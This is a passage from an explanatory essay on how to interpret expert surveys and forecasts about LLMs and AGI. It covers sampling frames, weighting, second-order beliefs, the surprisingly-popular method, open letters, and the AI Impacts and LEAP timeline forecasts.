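A better survey would give everyone the same definition of AGI, such as a score above 95 per cent on the ten-domain test by Hendrycks and colleagues, the threshold Khoja used in his forecast. It would also ask for percentages instead of words, name the methods that count as current, and set a date. If the questionnaire were too long for everyone to finish, the organisers could assign topics at random. With 160 respondents, a result of 76 per cent would still have a sampling margin of 6.6 points, but the respondents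 would not have chosen the topic themselves.

Each claim that people make about LLMs and AGI would have its own question. The published results would include how many people answered each question and the full spread of their answers.

1. *Larger LLMs alone.* If developers keep today's methods of training LLMs and increase only computing power, data and parameters, how likely is it that one of these models, without outside tools, will reach AGI by the end of 2040?
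2. *All current approaches.* If developers can enlarge and combine any of the AI methods on the attached list, but add no new ones, how likely is AGI by the end of 2040?
3. *LLMs plus a few new ideas.* If AGI does arrive, how likely is it that an LLM will do most of the system's reasoning, and that developers will have needed no more than three further advances, each about as large as the first reasoning models?
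4. *A different system.* If AGI does arrive, how likely is it that something other than an LLM, such as a world model, will do most of the reasoning and planning?
5. *Present systems.* Does any system available today meet the definition given here? If not, does one meet the definition you normally use, and what is that definition?

Answers to the first two questions can be checked against each other. The second allows everything that the first does and more, so a respondent who gives it a lower probability has probably misread one of them. The third and fourth assume that AGI arrives, so people who expect it in 2030 and people who expect it in 2090 can still agree about the route. The answers to these two need not add up to 100 per cent, because an LLM might stay at the centre but need ten advances instead of three.

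Two people who both chose "unlikely" in the AAAI survey might each answer 5 per cent to the first question and 15 per cent to the second. One, who expects somebody to add lasting memory to an LLM, might answer 70 per cent to the third question and 15 per cent to the fourth. The other, who works on robots that learn from video, might answer 15 per cent to the third and 70 per cent to the fourth.

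## Who counts as an expert, and what researchers think their colleagues believe

Even a well-worded question about LLMs and AGI will get different results from different groups. Organisers draw a survey's respondents from a list or group called its sampling frame. To find AI experts, they have surveyed members of scientific societies, authors of conference papers, readers of mailing lists, company staff and invited panels. No frame suits every purpose, because the question involves how developers train large models, how human intelligence works and what robots can do, and hardly anyone is expert in all three.

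### The groups that surveys use

The people around a scientific society such as AAAI know AI broadly, including areas that newspapers rarely cover, such as planning, logic and robotics. Many have built careers on methods other than LLMs and would like those methods to matter. A society probably reaches few of the engineers who train the largest models, because they gain little from joining. Fortune (2025) reported that a majority of "academics in the field" seemed to share LeCun's doubts about scaling, but a third of AAAI's respondents worked mainly outside academia.

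Researchers who publish conference papers are easier to define. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could contact who had published in any of six leading venues, including the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 15 per cent took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes several precautions against bias. The invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people who cared about AI risk had no special reason to reply. AI Impacts paid respondents and assigned most questions at random, whereas AAAI let people pick their topics. On average, 96 per cent of those who saw a question answered it.

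Because AI Impacts had a list of names, it could also look up people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate, and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates at 84 per cent of it. Those who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI sooner, so their lower response rate probably made the survey's forecasts a little later. A list of authors still leaves out company staff who don't publish. It also counts the views of someone who trains frontier models and someone who uses small networks to sort medical scans equally. University authors have a stake too, since they compete with the companies for students, computing power and attention.

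Mailing lists reach researchers in fields that AI conferences miss. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, advertised their survey on Bluesky, LinkedIn and seven mailing lists, several of them for neuroscience, linguistics or cognitive science. But with this method nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so there is no response rate, and those who reply are likely to be people who enjoy the subject.

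Organisers who invite a panel can choose which kinds of expertise to include, and their choice shapes the result. The panel for LEAP, a repeated forecasting survey, includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations (2026) surveyed 350 experts, who named regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over their regulators, among their main worries. Someone can know a lot about regulatory capture without knowing how reinforcement learning works.

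Early polls on AGI often surveyed people who happened to be at the same event. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom list a 2009 poll of 21 attendees at a conference about AGI, with an unknown response rate. People who think AGI is impossible seldom attend such conferences. A 2011 poll of a heavily overlapping group gave somewhat more guarded answers, so even a modest change in who is polled can affect the results.

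### Are today's LLMs intelligent?

Højer and colleagues offer the best evidence of how much opinion varies within the research community. Between November 2024 and January 2025 they collected 303 complete responses and 86 partial ones. Many people stopped when the questions moved from their own background to intelligence. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that even interested researchers struggle to say what they mean by "intelligence", though people also abandon online surveys out of boredom.

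Those who continued largely agreed about what intelligence requires. From a list of criteria, 86 per cent chose generalisation (handling new types of data and situations), 83 per cent adaptability and 83 per cent reasoning. These shares did not differ significantly by field, occupation or career stage. For each of the three criteria, between 54 and 59 per cent thought current LLMs lacked it.

29 per cent agreed that current LLM-based systems are intelligent, and 31 per cent strongly disagreed. For future systems based on similar technology, about 40 per cent agreed and 16 per cent strongly disagreed.

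The rise from 29 to 40 per cent is hard to interpret because the question about future systems began, "If current LLM-based systems do not satisfy your criteria for intelligence", which did not apply to the 87 or so people who had just said that they do. About 116 people said yes to future systems. If they included all 87, only 29 of the 213 sceptics, or about one in seven, would have expected similar technology to meet their criteria. "Similar technology" is also as vague as AAAI's "current approaches".

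The word "intelligent" isn't a weaker version of "AGI" either. When Højer and colleagues asked which of several animals and machines were intelligent, LLM chatbots came below ants and above amoebas. Anyone who ranks an ant above ChatGPT isn't judging intelligence by the ability to do most cognitive work, so they could consistently expect LLMs to take over office jobs and still refuse to call them intelligent.

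Opinion differed most by career stage and field. About 56 per cent of students and 48 per cent of postdoctoral researchers called current systems intelligent, but about 77 per cent of senior researchers disagreed. At those rates, a sample split evenly between students and senior researchers would have put the overall figure at about 40 per cent instead of 29. Senior researchers may remember earlier waves of excitement that came to nothing, or students may use the tools more. The evidence for a link with career stage is modest (*p* = 0.033), and Højer and colleagues tested several such links.

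Computational linguists were the most sceptical, with about 86 per cent disagreeing, followed by people who gave their field as AI, at about 73 per cent. In cognitive science and computational social science, about 45 per cent agreed. Human–computer interaction was the only field with a majority in favour, but only eight people from it replied. Computational linguists know language models well, but many have also spent years on theories of grammar that LLMs do without, and either could explain their scepticism. Højer and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups in their answers about future systems.

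Answers also varied with research goals. The 16.2 per cent who said they were trying to create intelligent technology were more likely than others to call both current and future systems intelligent. People who study how technology and society affect each other were more likely to disagree strongly. A goal can shape how a researcher sees a model, but researchers also choose goals they think are achievable, so the correlation doesn't show wishful thinking.

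Højer and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards Western academics. Of their respondents, 240 worked in academia and 59 in industry, with some counted in both. They suspect that the survey attracted people with an unusual interest in intelligence, in which case even 16.2 per cent would be too high. The survey also required yes-or-no answers about something that several respondents called a spectrum, and the researchers could not be sure that everyone meant the same thing by "reasoning". One odd result supports this last worry. Of those who marked what LLMs lack, 47 per cent did not tick "being situated in a physical environment", although ChatGPT has no body. Some of them presumably skipped whatever they considered irrelevant, so an unticked box does not necessarily mean that the respondent thought LLMs had that feature.

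### Whether company researchers should count for more

If students and professors differ this much, researchers at AI companies may differ from both. Some people think company researchers' opinions deserve extra weight because they see systems that nobody else does. Most academics have to wait for the public release. METR's testers examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in 2026, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called their access "unprecedented".

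The University College London survey shows how much that access can matter. It closed weeks before OpenAI previewed o1, when OpenAI's researchers already knew what reinforcement learning could add but almost none of the respondents could have. Companies also run the experiments that bear most directly on whether scaling works, and they publish few of them.

There are two reasons not to give the views of company staff more weight. Their employers have a financial interest in confident predictions of AGI, which, as Fortune noted, help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies spend on hardware. Staff also agree partly because of who joins and who stays. A person who thinks LLMs are a dead end is unlikely to apply to a company that works on little else, and may leave one, as LeCun left Meta.

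What employees of AI companies say in public may also differ from what they think. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", The Hill reported. Six of them signed anonymously. An anonymous survey would help reveal views that employees may withhold from interviews and posts under their own names.

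Colleagues also tend to make similar errors. If the errors of any two people in a group of *n* have a correlation of *r*, the group's average is only as informative as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. For 1,000 employees and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten independent people. Errors could easily be that correlated among people who see the same internal charts and eat lunch together. Academics' errors are correlated too, because they read the same papers, but probably less than those of people on one team.

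The strongest reason for caution is that Amodei and Hassabis, who have both seen unreleased models from their own laboratories, disagree about whether AGI needs further breakthroughs. An unreleased model shows what will be possible in a few months, but it is little evidence of whether the method will eventually stall. Company researchers therefore deserve more trust on whether current training methods are still bringing gains, but not on whether AGI will need something other than an LLM.

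### How weights can change a majority

Suppose a survey gets answers from 70 academics and 30 company researchers, and 80 per cent of the academics and 35 per cent of the company researchers doubt that scaling will lead to AGI. These rates are invented, since AAAI's published figure doesn't separate the two groups. If *w* is the weight given to academics, the overall share of doubters is 0.80*w* + 0.35(1 − *w*).

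| Weight on academics | Weight on company researchers | Share who doubt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (as sampled) | 30% | 66.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 75.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.5% |
| 30% | 70% | 48.5% |

Depending on how much weight academics are given, the same 100 answers can produce a three-quarters majority against scaling or a narrow majority that favors it or at least doesn't oppose it. The split is even when academics have exactly a third of the weight, because (0.50 − 0.35)/(0.80 − 0.35) = 1/3.

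Survey organisers normally weight responses to match the population. If half of all AI researchers work at companies, each academic in the example counts as 0.50/0.70 = 0.71 of a person and each company researcher as 0.50/0.30 = 1.67. But there is no agreed count of AI researchers, because the total depends on whether it includes a doctoral student, a software engineer at OpenAI or a statistician who fits neural networks. Weighting by expertise is also difficult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, so the weights can't be based on past accuracy.

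Weighting also magnifies the sampling error from small groups. Here, 30 company researchers account for 70 per cent of the weight, so the final figure has a margin of sampling error of about 12 points either way, compared with 8 points for the unweighted result. The apparent reversal to 48.5 per cent could therefore easily be due to chance.

Some majorities hold however academics and industry researchers are weighted, because a weighted average of two groups always lies between their separate figures. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) found that 82 per cent of academics and 58 per cent of industry respondents thought private firms had too much influence over their field, so any weighting gives a majority of between 58 and 82 per cent. Surveys should publish the figures for each group so that readers can check whether a majority depends on the weighting.

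### What researchers think other researchers believe

A second-order belief is what a person thinks other people in the field believe. These beliefs affect what researchers study and write. A doctoral student may avoid a topic she considers important because she expects reviewers to dismiss it, and a researcher may spend pages defending a view most readers already hold.

The NLP Community Metasurvey measured these beliefs among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language. Michael and colleagues ran it in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT was released. They targeted people who had co-authored at least two papers in the main NLP venues in the previous three years. By their count, 6,323 people qualified, and 327 of them, about 5 per cent, completed the survey. Americans made up 58 per cent of respondents but 35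 per cent of the members of the field's main society. Of the respondents, 37 per cent had heard about the survey on Twitter.

Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, then guessed what share of the target group would agree by choosing one of five ranges, from 0–20 per cent to 80–100 per cent. Michael and colleagues calculated average predictions by treating each guess as the midpoint of its range.

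Michael and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the data and computing power that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Respondents predicted on average that 47 per cent would agree, but only 17 per cent did, the largest gap between prediction and result in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggest that the public discussion of large models did not reflect what the field as a whole thought.

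Part of the gap may come from the method. Someone with no idea what colleagues think is likely to choose the middle range, which counts as 50, and enough such guesses would pull any average towards 50. That could also explain why respondents underestimated agreement that the field focused too much on scale (58 per cent predicted, 72 per cent actual). But it can't explain the predictions about linguistics. Half of the respondents thought that representations based on linguistic theory would be necessary for some important problems, so the middle range was the right answer, yet the average prediction was at least 12 points too low. Respondents thought their colleagues were keener on scale, and less keen on linguistics, than they actually were.

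The predictions might also have been right about the field, and the 327 respondents unrepresentative of it. If true support for the scaling claim were 47 per cent, opponents would have to have been 4.3 times as likely to respond as supporters, by the same odds calculation as for the AAAI survey. The recruitment methods were loose enough to cause some bias, but that much is unlikely.

In the same survey, 57 per cent agreed that recent large-scale modelling was a significant step towards AGI, and respondents' predictions of that figure were close. Since 83 per cent rejected the scaling claim, at least about 40 per cent must have thought that large models were progress towards AGI but that scaling alone would not solve even the problems of their own field. The 17 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that NLP researchers ruled out AGI from language models.

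People who were more confident in their predictions were not more accurate. The 5 per cent who were completely confident had the largest average error, at 20.9 points, while those who were only slightly confident had the smallest, at 18.5.

The 17 per cent figure may have changed a great deal since ChatGPT was released. Højer and colleagues see one sign of a shift. The 2022 respondents split evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language, whereas only 36 per cent of Højer and colleagues' respondents ticked understanding as something LLMs lacked. The change may be smaller than it seems, because 47 per cent of people also left the box for a physical body blank, so a blank box doesn't reliably show that someone thinks LLMs have the attribute.

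A later survey found a smaller error in a similar direction. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 conference authors in May 2024 when AI would be able to feel and perceive, which is a different question from when AGI will arrive. Respondents tended to think their colleagues expected this sooner than those colleagues did. But when respondents gave the year in which the probability would reach a given level, rather than the probability by a given year, they judged their own group's timeline accurately. People may therefore misjudge their colleagues less when the question is in a form they find easier.

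### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Predictions about other people's answers can expose misunderstandings, and they can also reveal the correct answer when most people get it wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a four-step method for doing this.

1. Ask everyone a question with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
2. Ask everyone to predict what percentage of the others will give each answer.
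3. Average the predictions.
4. Choose the answer that more people gave than the average prediction, even if it came from a minority.

Prelec and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they have heard of Philadelphia and know that it is in Pennsylvania. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg tend to realise that many others don't, so they expect to be in the minority. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree.

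Suppose it is common knowledge among idealised respondents that 90 per cent of them would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 per cent if it were not. Before thinking of an answer, they all consider the two possibilities equally likely. A respondent who answers yes then gives Philadelphia a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, and so predicts that 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 per cent will say yes. A respondent who answers no gives it a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 and predicts 66 per cent.

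Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60 people in 100 say yes and 40 say no. The average prediction for yes is 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 66 = 73 per cent. Yes received 60 per cent, less than predicted, and no received 40 per cent, more than the predicted 27. The surprisingly popular answer is therefore no, which is correct. This works because every prediction lies between 60 per cent, the yes vote expected if Philadelphia is not the capital, and 90 per cent, the yes vote expected if it is, while the actual vote matches whichever of the two is true.

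Prelec and colleagues tried the method on 490 questions, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of paintings. It made 21 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 per cent on state capitals but only 14 per cent on general knowledge, partly because respondents' predictions there clustered around an even split and so gave the method little information.

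For the 2022 claim about scaling, the method gives the majority's answer. Respondents expected 53 per cent to disagree and 83 per cent did, so disagreement was both the popular answer and the surprisingly popular one. The AAAI survey did not ask for predictions. If its respondents had expected 85 per cent of their colleagues to doubt scaling, the method would have given the minority's answer, because the 24 per cent who did not express doubt would have exceeded the predicted 15 per cent.

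Neither result deserves much trust. In theory, the method finds the answer best supported by the available evidence, but Prelec and colleagues warn that it can give the wrong answer when that evidence is incomplete or misleading. NLP researchers in 2022 had not seen reasoning models. Any large group of Americans includes someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but it's possible that nobody yet knows the fact that would settle a question about the future.

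It also matters why the predictions were wrong. In the Philadelphia case, they go wrong because an informed minority knows something the others don't. In 2022, they may have gone wrong because papers about enormous models attracted so much attention, in which case the 30-point gap reflected publicity. A calculation based only on answers and predictions can't distinguish these two causes. Researchers can look up state capitals and count how often the method gets them right. Prelec and colleagues also recommend the method for questions that nobody can verify, but their evidence comes from questions with known answers.

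### Open letters and famous names

People who want to show agreement among experts often cite an open letter instead of a survey. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the builders of American AI as "converging on a chilling consensus".

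A count of signers doesn't show what share of the people who could have signed did so. Andrew Trask, unusually, estimated that share for this letter by comparing the signatures on the first evening with staff numbers on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz quotes his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Signers made up 9.8 per cent of employees at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, or about 4 per cent overall.

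It would be just as wrong to conclude that the other 96 per cent disagreed. Some had not seen the letter, some agreed but worried about their jobs, and some never sign anything. The letter shows only that at least 4 per cent of these employees supported it. The University College London survey also received usable answers from only about 4 per cent of the people it invited. But those people could answer either way, whereas everyone who signs a letter agrees with it, at least on paper.

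"Employees" is also a much wider category than "experts". A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. It includes many senior researchers, but also a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. The opinions of non-technical staff help in judging the mood inside a company, but they are not technical evidence. However, Mowshowitz notes that much more than 4 per cent of the best-known people signed.

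Organisers win signatures by choosing words that people with different opinions can accept. Mowshowitz thinks this letter's vagueness is deliberate, and he approves of it. In their published comments, the signers disagreed about the tools they were requesting. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately pacing development would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred planning to panic. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped companies would design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

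The letter states that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but it does not address the route to AGI. A signer could accept that statement and still think the automated researchers will have to invent a replacement for LLMs, so the letter does not prove that insiders believe in scaling.

Other letters are even harder to compare. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that in the same week, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, backed a letter in favour of models that anyone can download. OpenAI signed that letter later and also endorsed the pacing letter, so the two were not opposing votes. In October 2025, more than 50,000 people, most of them not AI researchers, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The Center for AI Safety highlighted the five Nobel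 laureates among them and also mentioned religious leaders.

Lists of famous names have the same weakness on a smaller scale. If only 1 per cent of the authors University College London emailed held some opinion, its supporters could gather nearly a thousand qualified names, a few of them probably eminent. A sceptic can list LeCun, Marcus and Chollet, and a believer can list Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki. Each list proves that some serious people hold the view, which is useful for answering a claim that none do.

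Employees who sign a public letter asking the government for means to slow their own industry are acting against their apparent financial interest, which makes their concern more believable than claims in a press release. To learn how many of their colleagues share that concern, the letter's organisers would have to send the same text to every employee, let people answer yes or no anonymously, and publish the number who said yes, said no, and never replied.

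## What forecasts of AGI reveal about the route

The AAAI survey was unusual in asking about a method. Most large surveys of AI experts ask when AGI will arrive, and people quote the dates in arguments about LLMs even though those surveys didn't ask about LLMs. A predicted date gives some information about the route, but less than the people who quote it tend to assume.

### What a date implies

New methods take years to spread. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, but GPT-3 didn't come out until 2020 and ChatGPT until 2022. Someone who expects AGI within three years therefore leaves little time for a method that nobody has invented yet, while a forecast of 2070 leaves time for several.

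A researcher might think it equally likely that LLMs with some additions will be enough for AGI and that AGI needs a wholly new method. Suppose she gives AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if LLMs are enough, but 5 per cent if they aren't, because somebody would have to invent the new method, scale it up and make it work in about four years. Her overall chance is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 22.5 per cent. LLMs account for 20 of those 22.5 points, so if AGI did arrive by then, she should be 89 per cent sure that it was built on LLMs.

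That answer depends heavily on the 5 per cent, which assumes that people will do the inventing at their usual speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably exist sometime in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. Such a system might find a replacement for LLMs in months. If the researcher raises her 5 per cent to 20 for this reason, her confidence that an early AGI was built on LLMs falls from 89 to 67 per cent.

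A late date is harder still to interpret. One person may say 2060 because she thinks LLMs are a dead end. Another may expect LLMs to lead to AGI slowly, held back by governments or a shortage of electricity, and a third may be using a definition of AGI that includes physical work such as plumbing. In the fourth wave of the LEAP survey, panellists with similar forecasts had very different reasons for them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well at predicting the year's progress, so a late date doesn't show that someone has failed to notice how fast models are improving.

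### Two questions, 69 years apart

The AI Impacts survey of October 2023 is the usual source for the claim that researchers expect AGI around the middle of the century. It is now dated, since its 2,778 respondents answered almost a year before the first reasoning model was released. It is still useful because two ways of asking about the same event produced very different dates.

One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence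 by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but in the survey it was 69 years later. AI Impacts assigned most questions at random, so the gap can't be due to more cautious people having chosen the question about occupations.

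AI Impacts points out that the questions about tasks and occupations have had "very different answers" in every wave of the survey. In the 2016 wave, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task within 45 years. For full automation of occupations, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance within 50 years, an even chance within 100 and a 90 per cent chance within 200. In 2022 the even-chance dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Both dates had moved a long way by 2023, but the one for occupations was still much later.

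Some of the difference probably comes from what respondents had just been thinking about. Before the question about full automation of occupations, they were asked when machines would be able to do several particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents who have just thought of the hardest job to automate are likely to base their date for full automation on that job. The question about tasks had no such list before it, but it did include an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations had no such instruction, so people answering it were freer to allow for wars and collapses.

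The wording may also matter. Respondents may picture "every task" as a list of exercises, such as translating a letter or folding a shirt, while "every occupation" may make them think of a head teacher or a judge, and of the clients, responsibility and trust involved in the job. They may also forget the instruction to ignore adoption when the question is about jobs, because people discussing automation usually argue about adoption. Grace and colleagues don't know which of these explanations is right. AI Impacts could test the first explanation by giving half the respondents the occupations question without the list of jobs.

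The calculations behind such dates add further uncertainty. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the forecast for tasks combines 1,714 answers. Some respondents gave the years in which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Others gave the chance by set dates, and people who answer in that form tend to give later forecasts. Either way, each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

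The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. Suppose a respondent in 2023 gave full automation a 20 per cent chance within 50 years and said nothing about later dates. If the chance per year stays constant, the probability after *t* years is 1 − 0.8^(*t*/50), which reaches one half after 155 years, in 2178. If the yearly chance instead grows in proportion to the time that has passed, the probability reaches one half after 88 years, in 2111. Both curves fit the respondent's answer, so a date like 2116 partly reflects the curve that the analysts chose.

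Both forecasts, 2047 and 2116, come from the same survey of the same field, and a newspaper can report either date accurately. Anyone who takes 2047 to mean that researchers trusted scaling would have to take 2116 to mean that they expected to need something new. Averaging the forecasts would give a date between the two, but nobody has a good reason for weighting them equally.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the newer 2024 survey and sums up the expected arrival of advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". Those answers also predate most of the progress with reasoning models and agents. In AI Impacts' guide to its methods, project lead Katja Grace wrote that people should treat such forecasts as "rough estimates" and respond with more careful analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers.

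### LEAP and its dates

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 so that people could check experts' forecasts afterwards. About once a month, the institute asks the same experts a new set of questions and collects their reasons as well as their numbers. It plans to continue until 2028. Unlike AI Impacts, the institute chose its experts individually. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 of them: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy.

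The institute looked for people of high standing in each group. Of the computer scientists, 41 are professors, 30 of them at institutions ranked in the top 20. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes a large sample of the public and about 60 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in tournaments on world events. More than a third of LEAP's experts work on policy, so they don't represent AI researchers as a profession.

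In the first three waves this seems to have made little difference. The institute compared each pair of expert groups on every question that measured AI progress and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance would produce about 20. So economists and computer scientists expected broadly similar things, and reweighting the groups would not have changed the results much. But groups of about 70 people are too small to reveal modest differences, and the company staff are far too few to support conclusions about the leading laboratories. The comparison also concerned how much progress people expected, so the groups could agree on a date and still disagree about LLMs.

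In Wave 8 of LEAP, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The definition excludes physical work such as housework and plumbing, so LeCun's complaint about the missing household robot has no bearing on the forecast date.

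The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's central date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a central date of 2047.

The 2050 midpoint applies only to the 80 per cent of cases in which the panel comes to agree, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be a misleading summary. Multiplying the two answers gives a chance of about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The overall chance passes one half at around 2057. These figures are approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other, but the seven-year difference between 2050 and 2057 is large enough to matter.

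In a footnote to the same post, the institute gives a different definition that requires a system on the market to beat the best human at nearly all non-physical work. This is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but the system no longer has to cover every occupation. If panellists had different definitions in mind, their dates are not comparable.

The question is also harder to interpret because it asks whether the panel will agree. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a majority will recognise AGI if it arrives, and a 5 per cent chance that a majority will announce it by mistake if it doesn't. An answer of 80 per cent then implies an 88 per cent chance of AGI, because 0.88 × 90 + 0.12 × 5 is about 80. In practice, most people who joined a panel in 2025 will also be unavailable to vote in 2099.

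Expectations had already risen by then. Wave 8 repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's overall impact by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a "technology of the century" like electricity and 9 means a "technology of the millennium" like agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

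The wave also included a nearer-term question about METR's measure of the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to do it. The median expert expected models to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. For the end of 2026, their median forecasts were 3.4 and 3.5 hours respectively. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Reaching eight hours from there would take fewer than one and a half doublings.

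Several forecasters have brought their dates forward since May. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group behind the November update, had previously given the superhuman researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most and that AI experts had also underestimated it. The Wave 8 dates are the best recent record of a broad panel's views, but a repeat today would probably give earlier dates.

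### The share that became a probability

LEAP's best-known result on the speed of progress came from its first wave, and the institute at first misreported it. The survey gave panellists three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outdoes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The moderate one lies between them. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23 per cent for the rapid scenario and 28 per cent for the slow one, which leaves 49 per cent for the moderate one.

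In its November 2025 report, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, objected, as did titotal, a blogger on the same site. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal showed that the report had confused three quantities: the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that will choose it. The questionnaire asked for the share, but a footnote described the answers as the chance that the panel would choose "rapid", and the main text described them as the chance of rapid progress.

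A predicted share is not the same as a probability. For example, a candidate polling at 55 per cent of the vote may have a 90 per cent chance of winning. Similarly, a panellist who predicts that 30 per cent of colleagues will choose the slow scenario may be certain of that figure or merely think it the most likely one, and the answer doesn't show which.

titotal worked through the case of an expert who gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. This expert thinks that the panel will choose "rapid" with a probability of 90 per cent if progress really is rapid, and will choose it wrongly with a probability of 20 per cent if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or 36 per cent. If the expert instead expects 90 per cent of panellists to choose it in the first case and 20 per cent in the second, the average expected share is also 36 per cent. But the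 best answer to give depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores by squared error, which rewards the average, 36. A rule based on the absolute size of the error would reward the middle of the distribution, which is 20, because there is a 77 per cent chance that the share will turn out to be 20.

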